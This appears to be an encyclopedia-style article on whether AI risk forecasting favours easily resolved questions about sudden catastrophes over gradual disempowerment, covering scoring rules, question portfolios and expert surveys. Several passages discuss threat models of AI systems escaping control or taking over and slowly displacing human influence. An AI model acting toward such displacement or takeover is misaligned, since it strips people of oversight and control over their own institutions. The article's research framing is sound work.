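# Streetlight bias in AI risk forecasting: whether easily resolved questions about sudden catastrophes crowd out gradual harms

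## What makes a forecasting question scorable, and what gradual disempowerment is

Streetlight bias in AI risk forecasting is an alleged tendency to ask about sudden AI disasters, because they are easy to define and check, and to neglect slow harms that may matter as much. In this kind of forecasting, tournaments and online platforms ask people for numerical probabilities of future events and later compare the answers with what happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute applied the method to threats facing humanity, including AI. Critics suspect that a method built around checkable events gives a lopsided picture of what AI could do. Their suspicion is based on what it takes to grade a forecast and on how people could lose control of their future without any disaster.

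### From a question's wording to a score

A pundit who writes that something "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If it doesn't happen, the pundit can say that it almost did, or that it still will. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, give these evasions as the reason for holding tournaments. A forecasting question prevents them because its wording lets forecasters give probabilities and lets a judge say later what happened.

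One example is *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on the answers to questions. A judge could not settle this question from the headline alone, because it doesn't specify how long the AI may take or who has to confirm the result. Those details are in the resolution criteria, the written rules for which observations settle a question and how. The AI had to keep to the human contestants' time limits, but it could work in ordinary or formal mathematical language. Reliable publications had to report the result within a month of the contest. If any of these conditions was not met, the answer was "no". At one point before the contest, the market probability was 44%.

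*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher's announcement on 19 July that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. A judge could compare that report with the rules and resolve the question as "yes".

Forecasters use the term "operationalization" for turning a vague concern into a question with resolution criteria. Some of the original concern is lost even in a case this simple. In a discussion of *i bet usd500 on ai winning the imo gold medal by 2026*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that a medal would not mean AI had beaten humans at mathematics, because research takes different abilities. The criteria determine who won the bet, but not whether the medal was a good measure of what the bettors cared about.

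Scoring comes last. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against the outcome, and the best-known one goes back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier. Write *f* for the forecast and *o* for the outcome, with *o* = 1 if the event happened and *o* = 0 if it did not. The Brier score over *N* questions is the average squared gap:

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A person who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the outcome is "yes", the 44% forecast scores (0.44 − 1)² ≈ 0.31, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

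Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did much worse at forecasting the same achievement. Superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by that date, and experts in the relevant fields gave it 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Treated as plain yes-or-no forecasts, those probabilities score about 0.95 and 0.84.

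The rule also rewards honest forecasts, so statisticians call it proper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *f*. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so stating the true belief gives the lowest expected score.

One score could be luck, so a track record needs many. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013 had more than 200 questions. The winning team picked its superforecasters from the top 2% of its participants each year. That selection depends on someone recording the outcome, *o*, of each question. If a question never resolves, its forecasts can't be scored, and nobody learns from them whose judgment deserves trust.

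A long wait has the same effect while it lasts. The Forecasting Research Institute had outcomes for 38 of its tournament's 172 questions when it published its first results, and the next batch resolves in 2030. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the accuracy prizes for the 2024 and 2030 questions would likewise come only after those dates. (Researchers have tried to get round the wait with intersubjective scoring, which grades people on how well they predict other people's judgments.)

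The preference for near-term, checkable events therefore comes from the method itself, as its advocates acknowledge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that organisers can track accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cautions that specific, time-bound and verifiable questions do not represent the messiness of real situations.

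A deadline alone does not make a catastrophe question informative. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 0.1% chance and another gives it 1%, and the disaster doesn't happen by the deadline. Their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, a difference of less than 0.0001, even though their forecasts differed by a factor of ten. Results on ordinary questions have not so far helped to tell such forecasters apart either. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks.

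### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment, the harm at the centre of the dispute, is a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI takes over the work that gave people that influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though earlier writers had described parts of it. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, treats the 2025 paper as the central work in the literature and Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* as a precursor.

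Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people moderately well today partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They put more weight on the fact that these systems have always needed human labour and thought to run, and so could not drift very far from what keeps humans alive and willing to cooperate. As David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." This dependence is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

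The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP goes to labour. People can spend because they earn, and they earn because employers need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into other work. If AI can do that other work too, income stops flowing mainly to workers, and production follows human wants less closely. This can happen without any firm intending it, because companies that insist on human oversight of their decisions lose business to competitors that don't.

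Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer through investments or redistribution, and GDP may look excellent, while people's share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers' communities has tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on a large part of culture. Tom Davidson calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of self-described rough notes that test the thesis. He observes that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive.

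States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The paper's nearest historical case is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police and army would be in a similar position. It would also remove a check on its power, since human soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between social systems works in both directions. Voters can make the state step in if the economy stops serving people, but companies can also use their money to shape policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would restore household incomes, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. And because the incentive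 to replace people operates in the economy, culture and the state at once, there may be no healthy system left to correct the others.

Each step can be a reasonable local decision, such as choosing a cheaper supplier or a faster office, and none of this requires a breakthrough, a plot by machines or even a malfunction. The paper proposes measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the complexity of legislation, among other things. It leaves two research problems open, which are how to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised and how to tell useful assistance from displacement.

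The case rests on mechanisms, incentives and historical analogies, and parts of it are loosely argued. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. In an interview, Wiblin asked Duvenaud why the profits from AI systems would not make humans more powerful than ever if humans own those systems. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which owned the land but still missed most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He conceded, however, that humans might plausibly go on collecting a small rent forever.

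### One sudden and one gradual outcome

Two hypothetical outcomes show how sudden and gradual harms differ as forecasting questions. In the sudden one, an AI system attacks power grids and hospital networks, and a million people die within a month. In the gradual one, which takes thirty years, a democracy comes to get most of its revenue from AI companies and hands its civil service and police over to AI systems. It still holds elections, but they no longer change much.

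The attack can be dated to within a few days, so a question can ask whether it happens before 2040. Historians could argue for decades about when the democracy's decline began and ended. The decline might be half complete in 2040, with no rule for deciding whether the question resolves as yes or no.

A question about sudden catastrophe can use a number of deaths as its threshold, as several well-known definitions of AI catastrophe do. The nearest equivalent for gradual disempowerment is a definition like the one in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic means of regaining it, perhaps amid material prosperity. The definition is careful, but a judge could hardly apply it, because "meaningful" and "realistic" call for judgment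 and "permanently" covers all later years, which no observation made in 2040 can confirm.

Investigators of the attack would have a specific incident to examine, with logs and a chain of causes, even if governments disputed the findings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control as having no single agent leading to a single defining event. A government could become unresponsive because of AI, an ageing electorate, money in politics or all three.

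The contrast between sudden and gradual harms is least clear on whether anyone could still judge the outcome afterwards. Courts, statisticians and probably the forecasting platform itself would still be working after a million deaths, but human extinction, the most extreme sudden outcome, would leave nobody to grade a "yes". In the gradual case people would survive, but they might get their news and analysis through AI systems, and the bodies that normally assess the health of a democracy would have changed too. Kulveit and colleagues warn of harms that people may not easily recognise in advance.

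The future may also involve both gradual and sudden harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes slow damage that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. A well-written question about a sudden takeover would capture only the last stage of such a future.

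### The streetlight

The alleged bias is named after a joke. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to a dialect society's mailing list, traced it in print to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a policeman finds a man searching Copley Square at midnight for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. When the policeman asks why he isn't looking on Atlantic Avenue, the man says the light is better in Copley Square. In later versions, a drunk looks for a key under a street lamp.

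The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the philosophy of social science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), under the name "the principle of the drunkard's search". He thought the principle spoiled much work in the behavioural sciences and in the study of their logic. In *Methodology for the behavioral sciences* (1980), he listed it among researchers' common shortcomings, along with "the law of the instrument", the tendency of a boy with a hammer to find that everything needs pounding.

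The joke is a little unfair to forecasters, because the man in Copley Square knows he dropped the money elsewhere, whereas nobody knows whether AI's worst effects would come suddenly or slowly. Starting with easily resolved questions is sensible if they might capture those effects and take little effort to forecast. The criticism holds only if people forget how much those questions leave out.

The streetlight bias hypothesis consists of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The portfolio claim is that the full set of AI risk questions on a platform, or in a tournament or survey, leans towards discrete events, which happen at an identifiable time and cross a stated threshold. Anyone can test this by reading and counting the questions, though deciding what balance would be fair requires a view of the risks themselves.

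The claim about probabilities is that the resulting numbers are misleading. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to a sudden AI catastrophe and a separate 4% chance to a gradual one. If asked only about sudden catastrophes, the forecaster correctly answers 3%. That answer misleads people when someone reports it as the forecaster's total chance of an AI catastrophe, which is 7%. Readers who remember that the question excluded gradual catastrophes won't be misled, even if most forecasting questions are about sudden ones.

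The claim about priorities is that funders, researchers and policymakers follow the misleading numbers and so neglect gradual harms. To establish it, critics would have to show how funders and officials use forecasts, and that better forecasts would have changed their decisions. Showing that gradual harms are neglected is not enough, because neglect can have other causes. Duvenaud told Wiblin that work on gradual disempowerment is even more underfunded, in relative terms, than work on AI systems escaping control, and that it is far harder to make progress on.

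## How AI risk questions are chosen and what the resulting sets contain

The streetlight hypothesis rests on three claims, and the one about portfolios is the easiest to check because platforms publish their questions and anyone can sort them. Even if questions about sudden disasters outnumber the rest, ease of resolution may not be the reason. Forecasters might enjoy those questions, or the people who pay for questions might fear sudden disasters most. How questions get onto a platform gives some idea of which kinds to expect there.

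### From a proposal to a scored forecast

A forecasting question needs someone to propose it and someone to write its resolution criteria. Moderators then decide whether to publish it, forecasters decide whether to answer, the platform scores their answers, and a sponsor or the site's owner pays. A question about a slow harm can fail at any of these steps.

Many proposed questions come from the public. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes platforms that draw on their users for ideas, although most also employ professional writers and some may take commissions. It suggests that laypeople miss subjects that specialists would raise, and that specialists have little reason to help when their contribution would feel insignificant. Anyone can imagine a sudden disaster, but a person worried about a gradual loss of human influence has to work out which institutions or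 statistics would show the decline first.

The difference in effort between questions is most visible when they are being written. McCaslin and colleagues collected experts' informal ideas about early signs of extinction risk, turned most of them into forecasting questions, and published both versions. One expert imagined an accident or attack in which AI killed at least 10,000 people. The finished criteria fit in one sentence: AI causes 10,000 deaths within one year, before 2070.

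Another expert imagined powerful AI systems wrecking democracies and other institutions by 2030 while people responded badly or didn't care. The forecasting question based on this scenario has eight conditions. An AI system has to meet three standards, one of which involves exploring every room in the first level of an old Atari game. At least one of five signs of social decline also has to appear, such as a worldwide doubling of riots and attacks on civilians, or a net 2 million people passing from democratic to autocratic rule. The criteria don't require AI to have caused the decline, so once a capable enough system exists, an ordinary coup in a small country could resolve the question as "yes".

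The writers set no criteria for twelve ideas, not counting three more that they judged too similar to others. Several of the twelve concerned slow harms: declines in friendship and in trust in institutions, a runaway form of capitalism, and power concentrated in authoritarian states or a few corporations. But the twelve also included a new weapon comparable to the atomic bomb, so slowness was not the only obstacle to setting criteria.

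A trend can sound measurable and still be hard to write a forecasting question about. Sempere's 2023 essay, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of the share of labour that machines have automated. A restaurant owner may design a menu and a style of service that suit machines instead of replacing the existing staff task by task, much as portable music players offered a different experience instead of automating concert halls. A writer can ask several overlapping questions in place of one, but Sempere points out that this costs more and can bore forecasters, and that some ideas, such as "disempowering humanity", remain very ambiguous anyway.

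Moderators have reason to fear disputes over how questions are resolved. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a site where users earn points for accurate probabilities, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, meaning that it closed them without a result. The paper also reports that an expert with AI assistance took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a short-term question. Judging a thirty-year decline in human influence would take much longer, and the judgment would probably persuade fewer people, so a cautious moderator has good reason to send such a draft back.

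Manifold, the play-money site, gives question writers more discretion. One popular question there was whether Americans would consider AI a bigger existential risk than climate change by the end of 2028. Its author said they would resolve it subjectively unless a poll was available.

Once published, questions attract very different numbers of forecasters. In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress supported by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, each question drew about 25 to 35 forecasters. On Manifold, 1,023 people traded on whether an AI could generate a high-quality film from a prompt in 2028. The sites differ, and a casual bet takes less effort than a tournament forecast, but the gap is large. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that complex or technical questions attract fewer people because they are less fun, though they say nobody has tested this. They also found that questions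 by well-known public figures did unusually well, apparently because those figures already had a following.

According to Sempere, the Metaculus scoring rule rewards people for forecasting on many questions, which encourages them to research each one only briefly. Someone with ten free hours can score better by answering twenty questions than by reading about how automation affects the bargaining power of voters. Competitive scoring also gives forecasters a reason not to share their arguments. Those arguments are especially useful for slow harms, because a probability alone gives readers little idea of what the forecaster thinks will happen.

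Long horizons make feedback scarce and can also reward bad forecasting habits. Sempere gives the example of a world with a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. There is about an 82% chance that ten years pass without one (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). If that happens, a forecaster who said nearly 0% every year has a better record than one who correctly said 2%. People who learn on short questions may therefore come to assume that little ever changes, and apply that assumption to questions where it fails.

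Rewards can also bias forecasts if AI might transform society before anyone pays them. Sempere gives the example of a question about whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Forecasters have an incentive to lean towards "no", because a prize is worth less in a world where everyone is already rich. A question about permanent disempowerment would create a similar incentive, since points on a website might mean little to people who had lost control of their society.

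Money also affects which questions appear. Sempere writes that most platforms don't pay forecasters and even the well-funded ones pay badly, so forecasting remains a hobby that people tend to give up as their careers advance. A site that depends on trading has reason to prefer questions that attract many bettors and pay out soon, and a sponsor with a decision to make next year has little use for an answer that arrives in 2060.

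Charitable funders can be more patient, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study by McCaslin and colleagues. Sempere complains that AI forecasts have seldom helped any particular decision-maker. Questions about whether a given safety research programme will succeed, or whether a funder will renew a grant, might help more, but they might also make worse forecasting questions.

Most of these obstacles also affect questions about sudden catastrophe. Asking whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 takes less work than defining a loss of human influence, but the question gives no feedback for decades, and nobody could expect to collect a prize for a correct "yes". Questions about capability milestones, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test, face the fewest obstacles. The outcome is uncertain enough to be interesting, a judge can usually settle it, and forecasters get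 their scores within a few years. If these incentives shape which questions get asked, platforms should have many questions about milestones and few about harm of any kind.

### Rigor and relevance

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the difficulty of choosing questions as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A question is rigorous if a judge can resolve it clearly and soon, and relevant if the answer bears on what policymakers most need to know. The most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, by which time it could be too late to act, while questions that resolve quickly may have only a debatable connection to the long-run danger. Some critics dismissed early forecasting tournaments as trivia games for this second reason.

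Karger and colleagues recommend a portfolio that includes both rigorous questions of uncertain relevance and plainly relevant questions that are hard to resolve. For the rigorous questions, they suggest clusters of early warning signs, each with its own link to the long-run risk. Their example is a gradual change in which AI causes major disruption in white-collar labour markets by about 2040, and experts in 2015 nominated signs that might appear earlier. For the relevant questions, they recommend intersubjective scoring, so that forecasters get feedback within days.

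Some early AI forecasting questions were rigorous but of limited use. Sempere lists the first few from Metaculus's AI progress tournament: the number of language-processing preprints that researchers would post by 2030, the share of software and information services in US GDP, and the price-performance of graphics chips. These are slow trends that are fairly easy to measure, so gradual change can be the subject of a good forecasting question. But the three questions reveal little about whether people are losing influence, and it is hard to name a decision that depends on the number of preprints.

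The trade-off applies to sudden harms as well as gradual ones. Karger and colleagues open with a question about a great-power war in the 2030s that kills at least 600 million people. The harm would be sudden and the question highly relevant, but resolving it after the fact would be useless. A judge could at least eventually estimate the deaths, whereas it might never be possible to establish whether humanity had lost meaningful influence. An organiser could therefore follow the advice about mixed portfolios, fill every "relevant but hard to resolve" place with questions about extinction, and still leave out gradual disempowerment.

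### What the platform questions were about

In the most direct count, McCaslin and colleagues compared the topics of 265 AI questions from forecasting platforms with those of 75 questions based on their interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Of the platform questions, 253 came from Metaculus and Manifold. All 265 had resolution dates in 2027 or later, and those from Manifold had at least 50 traders each. A question could have more than one topic label, so the percentages are shares of all the labels in each set.

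| Topic | Interview-based questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (AI capabilities and investment) | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment (whether AI systems reliably do what people intend) | 20% | 12% |
| AI harms | 20% | 7% |

Measured by questions rather than labels, about 10% of the platform set concerned AI harms, compared with 33% of the interview-based set. Roughly 72% of the platform questions related to acceleration. This fits the incentives better than it fits a simple streetlight explanation, in which questions about sudden catastrophes crowd out those about gradual harms.

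The categories do not separate sudden harms from slow ones, however. In one of the study's examples of an AI harm, a large company's AI systems cause at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and a similar event follows within five years. The study classifies a question about whether people will talk to AI more than to other humans by 2070 as social, political and economic. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment would probably fall into that category too, where platforms had the larger share. Someone would have to reread the 265 questions with the sudden-gradual distinction in mind to learn which kind of harm is more neglected.

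The interview-based questions are not a neutral standard either. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and the interviewers asked specifically for events that would change their estimates of that risk. Economists or political scientists worried about a slow loss of influence might have produced a very different set. The staff also devised the topic categories from the interview-based questions, then applied them to the platforms' questions. The project ended in October 2023, so the count excludes platform questions published since.

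The study's appendix gives the full text of ten popular platform questions, which makes a finer sorting possible. Seven are capability milestones:

- generating a full-length film from a prompt
- beating a chess super-grandmaster with a language model
- passing a long version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from people
- answering questions about a novel
- matching graduate students in an exam
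- reaching the RoboCup organisation's ultimate goal for robot football
- emulating a human brain before anyone builds another human-level digital intelligence

One of the remaining three questions is whether OpenAI will announce that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and another is whether the United States will legally limit computing capacity. Both would be discrete events, but neither would be a harm. The last is the Manifold question about public fear of AI and climate change, the only one in the group about a slow trend. None of the ten questions is about a sudden disaster.

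The selection rules explain part of this result. McCaslin and colleagues needed yes-or-no questions for their comparison, which ruled out numerical forecasts, the natural form for many slow trends. They also excluded questions directly about AI causing human extinction. Ten questions chosen this way cannot show how often platforms ask about either kind of harm.

These questions show that ease of resolution is not the only thing that makes a question popular. The exam question resolves as ambiguous if nobody holds the exam. The brain question depends on whether an emulated person is "functioning, lasting, sane", which people could dispute at length, yet hundreds of people forecast on it. Forecasters seem willing to accept unclear criteria when a subject excites them, so the lack of questions about slow harms may partly reflect a lack of interest.

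Interest can also favour questions about power. In July 2024, one of the five most popular questions on Metaculus was whether an AI company would be a military power five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. This question is closer to the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues than a question about the number of deaths.

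Whether the portfolio claim holds therefore depends on how one reads it. Nine of the ten popular questions concern events that would happen at an identifiable time, but the subject matter of the ten leans towards what AI systems can do. A reader would learn little from them about either gradual disempowerment or sudden catastrophe.

### A panel with many slow variables

Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answer monthly surveys instead of browsing a site and picking the questions they like. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the three-year series in June 2025. The panel has more than 300 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters. About 1,400 members of the public also take part, and the institute weights their answers to represent the US population.

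Each survey, or wave, has a theme. Staff write the questions, sometimes after asking panelists for ideas, so popularity influences the questions less than it does on an open platform, and a dull but useful question can still get hundreds of answers. Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

Questions about gradual change were prominent from the start. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. The median expert also expected the share of adults who use AI every day for companionship or emotional support to grow from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040, and AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. The forecast for white-collar employment was 2% growth by 2030, well below the 6.8% expected if past trends continued. Panelists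 also forecast which of three scenarios of AI progress their colleagues would consider closest to reality, and the wording of that question later caused a dispute.

Other waves had a similar range, as three Forecasting Research Institute reports show. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes Wave 4, on AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers Wave 8, in which panelists returned to AI's overall impact on human society by 2040. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, on health, longevity, wealth and happiness.

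These questions are evidence that people can forecast at least some gradual change, but weaker evidence that anyone is tracking gradual disempowerment. LEAP's slow variables mostly measure how far AI has spread, and its effect on human control has to be argued separately. Hours of AI-assisted work could rise because people are getting more done or because they are becoming unnecessary, and Kulveit and colleagues left open how to tell those cases apart. Similarly, a person who confides in a chatbot every day may or may not be losing influence.

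### Wave 9: catastrophe beside backsliding and fraud

The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly kept its work on AI risk in separate projects, but it devoted LEAP's ninth wave to the subject, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. The wave is a good test of the portfolio claim because the staff could choose any risks and knew that the panel would answer.

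One question was about a fairly small disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Assuming it happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

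The institute counted an event as a global catastrophe only if more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it. Panelists estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe and forecast cybercrime losses under two scenarios. In one, AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

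| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

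Rapid progress multiplies the forecast risk of catastrophe by five in 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve in 2030, though from a tiny base. In their explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

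The median expert on the panel also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 10% for an AI-related one. The institute then calculated the share of total catastrophic risk that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share among experts was about 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Forecasters who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so bound up with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main dangers apart from AI substantial.

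One policy question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, and the median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected early action cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and EU AI Act powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a longer wait thought that companies' voluntary restraint would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication.

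Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The directive didn't meet the criteria because the company had already released the models. Even a discrete event with an exact date can closely resemble what the question writers had in mind and still narrowly miss the criteria.

The question about authoritarian backsliding is the closest in Wave 9 to a slow political harm. The Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as "authoritarian". Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and superforecaster expected the number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance of four or more and a 5% chance of five or more. Reaching four would mean that at least two of the US,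 Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada had become authoritarian. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

This question avoids two problems with the eight-part question about declining institutions. The index's publishers decide what counts as authoritarian, so the question writer doesn't have to. Nobody has to prove that AI ruined a particular democracy, because comparing forecasts with and without rapid progress gives an estimate of AI's contribution.

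An index of this kind still covers only part of gradual disempowerment. It should register a ruler's use of AI to crush the opposition. It might take much longer to register a loss of control in a country that still has free elections and a free press, but where AI systems have taken over so much of the economy and administration that votes change little.

Cybercrime is gradual in another sense, since it consists of many small crimes whose total grows. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's forecast for 2031 is about 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, and experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario reach at least $93 billion. Many expected deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages to drive the increase. Forecasters can score themselves on this question within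 a year or two, but it concerns money lost to criminals, which has little to do with who runs society.

Wave 9 included slow harms as well as sudden ones, which counts against the idea that organisers of AI forecasts ignore slow harms. The imbalance is in the definition of "catastrophe", which in this survey covered only mass death within five years. If half the world's large democracies became permanently authoritarian without such a death toll, neither the experts' 10% nor the estimate that AI accounts for two-thirds of catastrophic risk would include it. On this evidence, the bias lies less in AI questions in general than in the questions whose answers people quote as the risk of catastrophe.

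A 2026 survey is an exception to that pattern. It asked 272 experts to judge 24 kinds of AI risk, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Catastrophic outcomes in the survey included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody acts to reduce them.

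Organisers can therefore define a catastrophe to include political collapse. But under the broad definition, readers cannot tell from a 10% answer whether an expert was thinking of the loss of democracy or of financial losses. A five-year horizon also suits a rapid collapse better than a thirty-year decline.

### Automated question writing

If slow harms are missing mainly because questions about them take a long time to write, AI might help. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to reduce the work. Bosse and colleagues have built a system that writes and resolves questions on a large scale, though they built it to test AI forecasters, not to map AI risks.

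The researchers started with 2,500 pieces of text. Most were news articles, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts from a stock-picking tool. AI agents searched the web, drafted 14,073 questions and added resolution criteria to each. Questions were kept only if other agents gave them the top rating, "great", for both overall quality and freedom from ambiguity. An agent also had to answer "very certainly yes" when asked whether another agent could resolve the question automatically. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one draft in nine.

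From a sample that an expert checked by hand, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of the surviving questions needed to be annulled, half the historical rate on Metaculus. Every question had to resolve by 31 December 2025, about three months after the system wrote it. The researchers ranked timely resolution and probabilities away from 0% and 100% among their primary goals, and relevance to decisions among their secondary ones. Those priorities make sense for a test of forecasting skill, but applied to AI risk they would exclude both a loss of influence that takes thirty years and a catastrophe with a 0.1% chance.

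None of the 12 topics the researchers identified in the final set was AI. The largest were regulation, US public policy, and the economy and markets. Bosse and colleagues attribute the emphasis on current affairs to the news articles, so the absence of AI is weak evidence of how the system would handle AI risk given suitable material. They mention AI development as a possible subject for later versions and conditional questions as a promising extension. A user could also allow longer horizons and have the agents rate relevance more strictly than ease of resolution. In its present form, though, the system makes questions easier to produce by discarding the kind that take human writers the most effort.

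The set does include some gradual trends, such as coal's share of US electricity generation, electric cars' share of new registrations in Italy, and the number of homicides in Guatemala. The agents could write these questions because official bodies already publish the figures. Statistical offices don't publish a comparable series on the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, one of the measures Kulveit and colleagues proposed. Sempere argues for collecting data on AI regularly and creating forecasting questions from it automatically, years in advance. For slow harms, collecting the statistics may take more work than writing the questions, and writing questions faster would not supply the missing data.

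## How definitions of AI catastrophe came to rest on death counts

Mass death is only part of what philosophers mean by an existential catastrophe. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts such catastrophes by the kind of bad future in which humanity gets stuck: extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization continues in a terrible form with little or no value. A gradual loss of human influence could end in such a dystopia without raising the death rate.

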